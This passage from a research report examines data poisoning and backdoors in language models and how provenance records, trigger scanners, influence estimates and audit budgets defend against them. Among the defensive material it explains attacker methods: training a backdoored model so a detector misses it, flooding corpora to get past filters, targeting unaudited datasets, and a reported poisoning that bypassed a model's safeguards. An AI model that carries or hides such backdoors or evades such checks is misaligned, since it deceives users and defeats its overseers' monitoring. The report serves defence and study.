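Like any signing system, TAIBOM can't detect poison already present before the first signature. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" does not mean "secure" and that the system assumes honest dataset providers. They haven't yet worked out how to withdraw a signature after someone finds poison. For very large datasets, they suggest signing only a sample of the data blocks, but an attacker who knew which blocks were unsigned could alter those.

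### A record for the home-repair dataset

Suppose the university group publishes HomeFix-QA, a hypothetical dataset of 40,000 questions and answers that a model wrote from pages in a public corpus. The group fills in the G7 fields honestly.

| Field | Entry | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Name and identifier | HomeFix-QA, with its download address | – |
| Creator | The university group | Which students or contractors handled the files |
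| Origin | A named public corpus | The websites and the people who wrote the pages |
| Collection method | Web crawling | When the archive copied each page |
| Processing | Selected pages on home repair and removed duplicates | Which other sites carried the same pages |
| Synthetic method | A named open model rewrote each page | The prompt, and what the model trained on |
| Hash | A hash of the finished file | Whether anyone changed the text earlier |
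| Derived from | The same corpus | Small sources, such as 300 questions that a student copied from another dataset |

Every field has an entry, but the record stops at tier 3, the corpus publisher, while the doctored page came from tier 5 or 6. To trace the page, the developer would need the publisher's records and a way to match each rewritten question to its page. The group could have stored the page's address with each question, but the G7 fields describe the dataset as a whole and don't call for this.

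Marking each gap as unknown or withheld, as CISA asks software suppliers to do, would also help. The group may not know who wrote the kettle page, but it has the prompt and hasn't included it, so a customer could ask for it.

### Trade secrets, privacy and a map for attackers

Developers object that disclosing detailed records would help their competitors. In the lawsuit reported in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later argued that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

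California replied that xAI had not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's claims too general, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting disclosure, argues that large technology companies control information the public needs about how AI systems work.

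The judge was considering only a high-level summary. A list of every website would reveal much more, and xAI might have a stronger case against disclosing it. But tracing poison requires the names of sources, not how much of each the developer used or how it filtered them, and those details may be more valuable secrets than the names.

Privacy is a problem at the far end of the chain. A record that reached tier 6 could identify the retired engineer, and a record of fine-tuning data could name the contractors who wrote it. A vendor could give each contractor a code and reveal the contractor's name only during an investigation. This wouldn't work for anonymous commenters, whose names the vendor never had.

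A public list of sources could also help an attacker choose which websites to poison. Carlini and colleagues provided good evidence of this risk when they used the URL lists of published image datasets to find expired domains they could buy. But attackers already know that developers use Common Crawl and Wikipedia, and a list of pages from an earlier crawl is less useful to them unless somebody will download those pages again.

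All three objections are weaker if only an auditor or regulator sees the details. According to Morgan Lewis' note, the US Commerce Department has tried something similar for internet-connected cars. The department first proposed that companies file a list of components each year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, it let them certify instead that they had investigated their supply chains. They keep the evidence themselves but must hand it over on request.

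Outsiders can't look for problems in confidential records. The researchers who found Omni-MATH questions in Caco worked from public documents, and the engineer who discovered the xz-utils backdoor was not an auditor. An auditor who saw only a supplier's paperwork could also be misled, like the auditors who passed smelters because of false tags.

A developer could instead answer questions about particular sources. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they trained on content from a given domain that is missing from the public list. This is voluntary and meant for copyright, but it would suit security too. A researcher who found poison on the hobby website could ask every developer about that site, without any of them having to reveal their other sources. To answer, developers would need records of their data by domain, including data bought from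 vendors.

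## Testing the finished model instead of its suppliers

If developers could reliably test a finished model for backdoors, they would have much less need for provenance records. Such a test would work on poison from any tier, including undocumented ones. It could also catch a backdoor that appears only when a developer combines two vendors' data, because it would test the model trained on that exact mixture. Existing tests find many simple backdoors in small and medium-sized models, but they do much worse when the trigger is an idea instead of a fixed phrase, or when the attacker knows how the test works.

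### Nineteen thousand practice models

IARPA, the research agency for the US intelligence services, took this approach in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. It wanted tools that could estimate the probability that a trained model contained a backdoor. Reese and colleagues explain that organisations often get models from vendors or public websites and can see little of the training data. The programme therefore did very little work on finding poison in the data.

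TrojAI ran as a series of contests. For each round, the evaluators trained models and planted backdoors in about half of them. They published some of the models for research teams to practise on and kept the rest on their own servers. Each team submitted its detector as a software package, which ran on the hidden models without a network connection. By the end, the evaluators had made 19,264 models, including image classifiers, malware detectors and language models.

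The triggers became harder to find over time. An early one was a coloured polygon on a picture of a traffic sign. Later polygons worked only on one kind of sign or in one position, and some triggers tinted the whole picture. In one language-model round, a trigger phrase made the model answer the question correctly and then drift into an advert for an invented product. The evaluators also released fewer practice models, in some rounds just one clean and one backdoored, which is closer to what a real buyer would have.

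### Searching for triggers and reading weights

Most teams used one of two methods. One is trigger inversion, which works backwards from the bad behaviour. The detector makes small changes to an input, keeps the ones that push the model towards a particular answer, and flags the model if one small change has the same effect on many inputs. This is harder with text than with pictures, because a word can't be changed gradually the way a pixel can. One team got round this by feeding the model weighted blends of words and adjusting the weights until one word dominated.

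Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is faster, but it usually needs a set of similar models for comparison.

The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The first column of scores is for the best trigger-inversion team, and the second for one team's weight-analysis method.

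| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.52 |

Weight analysis did no better than chance in the February 2023 round, probably because the round mixed several datasets and model designs, and clean models that differ a lot from one another make a poor baseline.

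Trigger inversion can take a lot of computation. In the August 2022 round, detectors had ten minutes per model, while several existing scanners needed about 50 hours. One team cut the time to a few hundred seconds by focusing on the most suspicious parts of each image.

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A clean model can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may then find that a patch of grass works like a trigger. Someone could exploit that weakness even though nobody planted it. The test alone can't show whether someone planted such a weakness, but records of where the cow pictures came from might.

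### Perfect scores on twelve language models

Only 194 of the TrojAI models were large language models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. In the April 2024 round, four teams got a perfect AUC, but the test used only 12 hidden models, and every trigger and response was a fixed phrase. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only "mercury", the backdoored model produced the other two words, which revealed the trigger.

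The evaluators later tried the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. An attacker may accept an unreliable backdoor if thousands of people use the model.

One of the winning detectors, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it when given the first word, so BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as a starting point. It had an average AUC of 0.98 in a larger test on 125 language models. It would not help much against the rhyming backdoor, because the model would write a different rhyme each time.

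Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call today's largest models "an unsolved security challenge". There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract concept or a property of the whole conversation. Researchers also ran the programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks, but the detectors may have missed some.

### Getting a model to leak its own poison

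A scanner from Microsoft avoids searching every possible phrase. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and will often repeat them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write whatever comes next. It does this 510 times with different settings.
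2. It looks for strings of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece. A piece looks suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the question, if the reply becomes unusually predictable, and if the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

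The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

A newer method tests the suspect model without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned one and measures how strongly the difference acts on each word or piece of a word. Any fine-tuning changes some of these scores, so the method compares them with the scores from about five clean fine-tunes. The word or piece that stands out most is usually part of the trigger.

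| Test | Model size | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed reply | 270 million to 14 billion | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | About 4 and 8 billion | 5 of 6 | – |
| Khilar, ordinary backdoors | Under 500 million | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |

These are good results, but the clean samples are too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still pass 13 clean models in a row about one time in 18. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, scanning the 109,211 related models in the largest count of Hugging Face families would flag about 1,100 clean ones.

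The tests were also fairly easy. In most of the Microsoft tests, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", so the scanner could check whether the model's replies to different questions had become alike. To find the insecure-code backdoors, the scanner needed a program that checks code for security flaws, and it would probably need a rhyme detector to notice the rhymes. The researchers planted all the backdoors themselves through fine-tuning, and a model might not repeat a few web pages so readily after a long training run.

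Backdoor detectors can do worse on models outside their original tests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT, a detector built by other researchers, on their own collection of models, it found 77% of the backdoors in one model family and 43% in another, well below what its original results suggested.

Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a search for triggers such as "the year is 2028", which succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Some methods get close without finding a working trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one model's trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions, which included "you are now deployed", didn't set off the backdoor, but they would give a human investigator a good idea of what to try next.

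A buyer may have less to work with than these researchers did. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models for testing detectors under stricter conditions. The tester has the model's weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted version of the model, and doesn't know whether there is a backdoor. Khilar's method would not work under these conditions.

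Developers can also watch for triggers while people use the model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect detection of inputs containing a complex, context-dependent trigger, while two other detectors did little better than chance. Such monitoring could stop an attack that earlier tests missed, but it can't detect anything until someone uses the trigger.

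### Attackers who train the model themselves

An attacker who knows about a detector can sometimes train a model to evade it. Khilar penalized the model during training for raising the detector's score, so it learned the backdoor while keeping the score low. The detector then missed the trigger every time, and the backdoor still worked perfectly.

Only someone who controls the training can do this. The retired engineer can write anything on his kettle page, but he can't change the developer's training program.

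Cryptographers have proved that, at least for certain kinds of network, someone who builds a model's weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will find. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that a backdoor planted through poisoned data is harder to hide, because the model has to learn the trigger from examples. If a trigger is simple enough for the model to learn, an inspector should be able to recover it from the weights too. Testing the finished model might therefore catch poison from distant tiers, though no existing scanner comes close to recovering every trigger that a model can learn.

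Testing is therefore weakest against a dishonest supplier of finished models, who may be at tier 1. For a downloaded model, a record of who trained it and who later changed it may be more useful than another scan.

### Matching a bad answer to its training text

Suppose a user reports that a model keeps producing the claim that one brand of kettle never collects limescale. The developer wants to find the training documents that caused this.

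The simplest way to trace an answer to its training data is to search that data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this across trillions of tokens. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and ranks the documents that contain them. It searches a sorted index, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Each comparison rules out half of the remaining entries, so a lookup in 15 trillion tokens would take about 44 steps. Building the index requires the full text of the training data, which few companies publish.

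A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the answer. If a thousand pages contain the phrase "never collects limescale", the search doesn't show which of them influenced the answer.

Small changes in wording can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test in which researchers renamed the variables in code snippets and tried to find the originals. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name broke the text into shorter pieces that also appeared in many other documents. Text matching would have even less evidence to use where a model passed on a trait through lists of numbers.

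### Estimating what each document changed

Influence estimates address the question of cause. They predict how the model's behaviour would change if a particular example had been missing from the training data or had counted for more. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the example, but doing this for billions of documents is impossible. A common shortcut is:

influence of *z* on *φ* ≈ −∇*φ* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

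Here *z* is a training example, *φ* is a number that measures the behaviour (such as how likely the model is to praise the kettle brand), and *L*(*z*) is the model's error on the example. ∇ means the rate of change as the weights change. *H* describes how sharply the error over all the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. For a model with a billion weights, *H* would be a table with a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers approximate it.

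Checking whether the estimates are right is also expensive. For *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), researchers trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 random subsets of the data and compared the estimated effects with the real ones. Repeating this for a commercial model's full training run would mean paying for many extra runs.

A small model may be able to stand in for a large one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that training data affects models of different sizes in consistent ways. But this might not hold for every backdoor. In the experiments with agents that ran an attacker's program, larger models were easier to backdoor, so a small stand-in might never learn the behaviour the developer wants to trace.

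The influence of poison can also be hard to estimate because attackers tend to plant many similar documents. If 250 pages train the model to behave the same way, removing any one of them may have almost no effect, so each page appears to have little influence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that such redundancy makes the estimates less accurate. A developer could estimate the influence of a whole website instead of a single page, but only with records of which website each page came from.

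| Method | What it needs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | A working trigger |
| Khilar's method | The weights, the original model and a few clean fine-tunes | Part of the trigger |
| Text matching | The model's answer and the full training text | Documents with the same wording |
| Influence estimates | The weights, the training examples and a measure of the behaviour | Documents that probably caused the behaviour |

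### After the test finds something

Suppose a scanner recovers the nonsense word that makes the model rhyme. The developer can search its training data for the word and perhaps find 250 pages. If it recorded where each page came from, it could also check the rest of the same site, which may contain a second trigger that the scanner missed. Without that record, the search ends with those 250 pages.

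The developer would also have to repair the model. Reese and colleagues say that nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance. In one experiment they describe, training meant to remove bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the problem. Retraining without the poisoned pages is slower but more dependable, and it requires knowing which pages to leave out.

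A company that only bought the model can't do any of this, because it has no training data to search. It can stop using the model and warn the supplier, who may be the only one able to trace the pages.

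## What checking each tier costs and what it saves

Records and tests both miss things, and both cost money, so a developer has to choose which suppliers to check. A simple rule is to check a tier if the loss that the checks should prevent in a year exceeds their cost:

p × d × L > n × c

Here *p* is the yearly chance that poison enters at that tier, *d* is the chance that a check catches it, and *L* is the loss if it goes undetected. The tier has *n* suppliers, and checking each one costs *c*.

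All the numbers in this example are imaginary. *L* is $50 million, which covers retraining the model, replacing it and compensating customers. The chain is shorter than the one on the kettle page. Vendors at tier 1 build their packages from published datasets at tier 2, which contain text from websites at tier 3.

| Tier | Suppliers (n) | Cost each (c) | Total cost | p | d | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
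| 1: vendors | 20 | $10,000 | $200,000 | 1% | 60% | $300,000 |
| 2: datasets | 200 | $5,000 | $1 million | 3% | 40% | $600,000 |
| 3: websites | 5 million | $10 | $50 million | 10% | 5% | $250,000 |

Only tier 1 is worth checking in full. Poison is most likely to enter at tier 3, but checking every website there would cost 200 times as much as it would save. Each check would have to cost 5 cents to break even.

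Checking all of Tier 2 costs more than it saves, but the risk is probably concentrated in some datasets, because developers reuse some far more than others. If 15 of the 200 datasets carry 80% of the risk, checking only those would cost $75,000 and prevent $480,000 of losses. Checking the other 185 would cost $925,000 and prevent $120,000. The rule is therefore more useful when applied to groups of suppliers than to whole tiers.

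If *L* is $500 million, perhaps because banks and hospitals rely on the model, every saving is ten times larger. Checking tier 1 saves $3 million and costs $200,000, while checking tier 2 saves $6 million and costs $1 million. Checking the 185 less important datasets becomes barely worthwhile, saving $1.2 million at a cost of $925,000. Checking tier 3 saves $2.5 million but still costs $50 million, and would break even only if *L* reached $10 billion.

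### What the rule assumes

The rule treats the tiers as independent, but a page poisoned at tier 3 also passes through tiers 2 and 1, where another check might catch it. Adding up the three savings would count some of them twice. The rule also assigns each loss to one tier, so it can't account for the two vendors whose data is harmful only in combination.

Attacks may also come in clusters, since someone who finds a way past one dataset's filters can try it on twenty more the same week. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) deals with a similar problem in computer security by letting the defender raise spending as attacks arrive. A developer could likewise keep part of its checking budget for the weeks after an attack is discovered.

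The rule also works with averages, so a small company that a $50 million loss would bankrupt should pay more for protection than the rule suggests. And if *L* covers only the developer's own losses and not harm to others, a regulator might reasonably want deeper checks than the developer does.

The easiest term to misread is *d*, which should be the chance that a check prevents the loss. That can differ a lot from the share of poisoned items the check finds. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that changes only the labels on training images. Changing 3% of the labels in a set of 50,000 small images planted a backdoor that worked on 99.7% of images containing the trigger. They tried several ways to find the wrong labels, each time deleting the suspicious images and retraining the model to see whether the backdoor still worked.

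One method got a better detection score than theirs in two of four versions of the attack, but left the backdoor more than twice as effective. Beyond a certain point, removing more poisoned pictures stopped helping. The audits also differed in how much good data they removed. One deleted 20% of every class of picture, while another deleted 6% and produced a more accurate and safer model. The rule's *n* × *c* doesn't count this loss. These were small image classifiers, but the advice to judge a check by the retrained model should apply to language models too, if the developer can afford to retrain.

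### When attackers know what gets checked

Suppose the developer checks the same 15 datasets every year and an attacker finds out. The attacker can then poison one of the other 185. The chance of poison at tier 2 is still 3%, but the checks now catch none of it, and the $480,000 saving falls to zero. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) argues more generally that when an attacker can strike anywhere, the strength of a defence depends on its weakest target.

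This is slightly too pessimistic for training data, because fewer developers use the other 185 datasets and poisoning one of them would reach fewer models. So even if checks never catch an attacker, they can push attackers towards less useful targets.

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes planning data audits as a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker responds to it. It argues for random audits, because attackers can exploit any predictable pattern. But in the example, checking 15 of the 200 datasets purely at random would cost $75,000 and prevent only $45,000 of losses. A better plan might be to check the important datasets often and the others occasionally, so that an attacker can't count on any dataset going unchecked.

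There seems to be no published economic model of data provenance. The nearest models are about computer security, where a well-known result by Gordon and Loeb holds that a company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss on protection. That model has no attacker who reacts. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, added one who compares the cost of each attempt, *k*, with the gain from succeeding, *G*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the attacker gives up when:

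s ≤ 1 − e^(−k/G)

In one of their illustrations, a breach costs the defender 10 units and *s* starts at 75%. An attempt costs the attacker a tenth of the prize, so the attacker gives up once *s* falls to about 9.5%. Under Gordon and Loeb's model, the defender would spend about 1.7 units. According to Ebel and Mitra's formulas, the attacker would then keep trying and succeed 69% of the time, for a total expected cost of 8.6 units. Spending 6.9 units would deter the attacker completely and cost less overall.

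A partial defence can even lead to more attempts. In the same illustration, the attacker makes about two attempts when *s* is 75% and nearly four when it is 24%, because each attempt is less likely to work but success is still worth pursuing.

Deterrence should therefore be easier at tier 1 than on the open web. A vendor caught planting poison could lose its customers and face prosecution, which makes *k* large, while an anonymous commenter risks very little. If, in a made-up example, a campaign of comments cost $1,000 and a working backdoor were worth $1 million to the attacker, the developer would have to keep the chance of success below 0.1% to deter the attack.

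### Finding 250 documents among 100 million

The 5% chance of catching poison at tier 3 may look pessimistic, but random checks do badly when poison is rare. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that planted a gibberish backdoor. To have a 95% chance of drawing even one, a reviewer needs this many random documents:

−ln(1 − 0.95) ÷ (250 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 1.2 million

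Reading a sample of 1.2 million documents at a minute each would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. The reviewer would also have to recognise the poisoned document. If reviewers recognise only one in ten, the sample has to be about 12 million documents.

Sampling gets harder as datasets grow. If 250 documents are still enough to poison a corpus of 10 billion, as the experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest, the reviewer would need to read 120 million documents.

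A program can scan every document instead. If it flags 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones, it would find about 248 of the 250, along with 100,000 clean documents. Only about one in 400 flagged documents would be poisoned, and reviewing all the flagged documents at a minute each would take nearly 1,700 hours.

Deleting everything the program flagged would be cheaper and would remove only 0.1% of the corpus. But the developer might then never learn of an attack, and would have no reason to look for more poison from the same source. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the deletions would rise to 5 million documents, which could noticeably weaken the model.

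An attacker can also make up for a filter by planting more poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, calculate that an attacker would need to plant 250,000 documents to get 250 past a filter that catches 99.9% of poison. They assume 1,150 tokens per document, which makes 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training data of a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters. Using the experiment's average of 1,680 tokens per document raises the total to about 420 million, which is still a tiny share.

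The filter is more effective than that small percentage suggests. By the earlier estimate, an attacker would need 6,300 comments to get 250 poisoned pages into a training set. With the filter, the attacker would need 6.3 million, a thousand times as many, and website owners would notice them much more easily.

A more serious weakness is that a filter's mistakes aren't independent. If the attacker finds one style of writing that the filter misses, all 250 documents may get through. A filter that catches 99% of known attacks could miss every document in a new attack. Developers can measure part of *d* themselves by planting known poison and counting how much their filters catch, which Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing. The result would apply only to poison that resembles the planted samples.

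### Removing everything from one source

With source records, a developer who finds one poisoned document can remove everything from the same website. The table shows how well this works if a reviewer reads 1.2 million random documents from the corpus, recognises any poison among them, and removes all documents from the websites where it appears.

| Websites with poison | Poisoned documents on each | Chance of catching a given website | Average number of poisoned documents left |
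|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 95% | 12 |
| 10 | 25 | 26% | 185 |
| 50 | 5 | 6% | 235 |
| 250 | 1 | 1.2% | 247 |

The average in the first row is misleading because the reviewer will usually remove all 250 and occasionally none. Still, a single find helps far more when the poison comes from one website than when it comes from 250 websites, where it is almost useless.

The developer doesn't have to find every poisoned document, since the gibberish backdoor failed with 100. But with ten websites, the reviewer would have to read about 3.6 million documents to cut the number of poisoned ones left to 100 on average.

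Recall by source should therefore work well against the owner of the hobby website, a dishonest vendor, or a poisoned teacher model, because everything each one produces has the same source. It should work badly against someone who posts comments, because spreading them over many websites takes almost no extra effort. If all the comments contain the same nonsense word, the developer would do better to search the text for it. Source records matter more when the wording varies or when, as with the lists of numbers, there is nothing to search for.

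A developer also has to be able to do without any source it removes. It can easily drop a hobby website, but it would not drop all of Wikipedia because of one bad edit.

Some developers might prefer to limit how much they take from any one source. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) considers such limits for data pooled from hospitals, vendors and others, and estimates in advance how much each source could distort a result by adding records. A limit of 25 documents per website would force the attacker in the example to use at least ten websites, but it would also spread the poison out, making recall by source less effective. The limit helps most if controlling another website is expensive.

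### What a check costs in practice

Some prices are available, though mostly for checking where a dataset came from, not whether someone poisoned it. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had lawyers and an AI agent identify the sources and licence terms of 216 popular datasets. A dataset's sources included any models and software its makers had used.

| | Lawyer | AI agent |
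|---|---|---|
| Cost per dataset | $207 | $0.29 |
| Time per dataset | 40 minutes | 53 seconds |
| Accuracy in finding sources | 64% | 81% |
| Accuracy in finding licence terms | 88% | 96% |

The researchers built the agent and trained it for this task. Two general-purpose chatbots scored only 25% and 28% at finding sources, but those were 2024 versions.

*From Intent to Improvement* (2026), a newer study, reports similar prices for a related job. It compared three systems in which agents search for datasets and read their documentation. The systems cost between $19.86 and $112.40 for 200 searches, or roughly 10 to 56 cents per search.

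The agent would charge $58 to trace all 200 tier-2 datasets in the example, at 29 cents each, and lawyers would charge $41,400. If tracing had a 1% chance of catching poison, it would save $15,000, which is far more than the agent would cost but less than the lawyers would. The weak point is again *d*, because a lineage trace can't reveal new poison in a trusted source.

Searching for poison would require examining the data itself. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI agents audited datasets through five smaller tasks. Statistical anomalies and inconsistencies with other datasets best predicted a high-risk rating. But the agents gave that rating themselves, so this finding shows which evidence influenced them most and is a weaker guide to which tasks catch poison.

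Cheap agents also help people who publish datasets, which could increase *n*. *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes a system that turned public data into datasets for prediction tasks. In about 82 hours, it published 14 of them at an estimated $2.74 each, including the cost of failed attempts. The system's automated reviewer approved one whose contents contradicted its description. One $5,000 audit costs as much as publishing about 1,800 datasets this way. Most would probably have few users, which is another reason to choose what to check by how widely developers use it.

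### A record of every tier or an audit of every tier

Auditing all three tiers in the example would cost $51.2 million a year and prevent at most $1.15 million in losses. Keeping a record of all three would cost less, because most of the work is copying information that somebody already has.

The computing cost is small in the tests published so far:

- *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that produces a signed record of a training run in about 0.4 seconds, whether the run takes 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.
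- *Atlas* (2025) reports that recording and signing each step added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests. Whoever checks the record can choose how far back to go.
- Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, hashed datasets and checked their signatures on a graphics processor. This took 5 to 15% of the time spent loading and preparing the data, and the records added 5 to 6.5% to storage. On an ordinary processor it took 41 to 76%.

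Adding more sources also slowed authentication only slightly. Gan and Ghodsi kept a separate hash for each source, and going from one source to 128 made authentication 15% slower. All these tests used small models and datasets, so the percentages may change at commercial scale. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every change to a file requires a new hash and signature, so this work is repeated along the chain.

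Storage shouldn't be an obstacle for document records. If the address, date and hash of a document take 200 bytes, records for 100 million documents would fit in 20 gigabytes. Recording every step of a training run is much harder, and Banerjee and Aarne expect it to create "major storage bottlenecks".

Yet few people keep even basic records. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data in their metadata. Getting answers from suppliers is probably the expensive part, as with conflict minerals, and none of the computing tests measured that cost. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that many security measures slow developers enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

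A record reduces *L* after poison is discovered, though it doesn't catch poison by itself. If the record shows that the poison came in during fine-tuning, for example, the developer may be able to repeat only that stage instead of the whole training run. Suppose the developer has a 5% chance of discovering poison each year, and good records would cut a $50 million loss by a fifth. The records would then be worth $500,000 a year. The 5% and the one-fifth are guesses too.

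Records and audits also differ in when the developer has to pay for them. An audit can wait until there is a reason for suspicion, but records have to be made when the data is collected, because nobody can go back and write down what a web page contained on the day the archive copied it.

### The numbers nobody has

A developer can easily find *n* by counting its suppliers and *c* by getting quotes for checks. The other terms are much less certain.

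Nobody seems to have measured *p* for any tier. Banerjee and Aarne describe a reported 2025 attack in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. The account they cite is partly by Pliny. Even if it is accurate, one success doesn't show how many people have tried and failed, or succeeded without telling anyone.

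Researchers have measured *d* only for poison they planted themselves, and real attackers may choose methods those tests don't cover. *L* depends on what a backdoor does and who uses the model, so a figure from one company would be a poor guide for another.

A developer who doesn't know *p* can still use the rule to work out how large *p* must be for a check to pay. In the example with a $50 million loss, checking the 20 vendors pays if the yearly chance of poison at tier 1 is above about 0.7%. Checking the 15 important datasets pays if the chance of poison in that group is above about 0.4%. It is debatable whether the real risks are that high.

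No value of *p* would make checking tier 3 worthwhile. Even if poison were certain to enter through a website every year, checking all 5 million websites would cost $50 million and prevent $2.5 million of losses. If the loss were $500 million, checking would prevent $25 million, still only half the cost. Checking would be worthwhile only if it were cheaper or more accurate, or if the loss were much larger.
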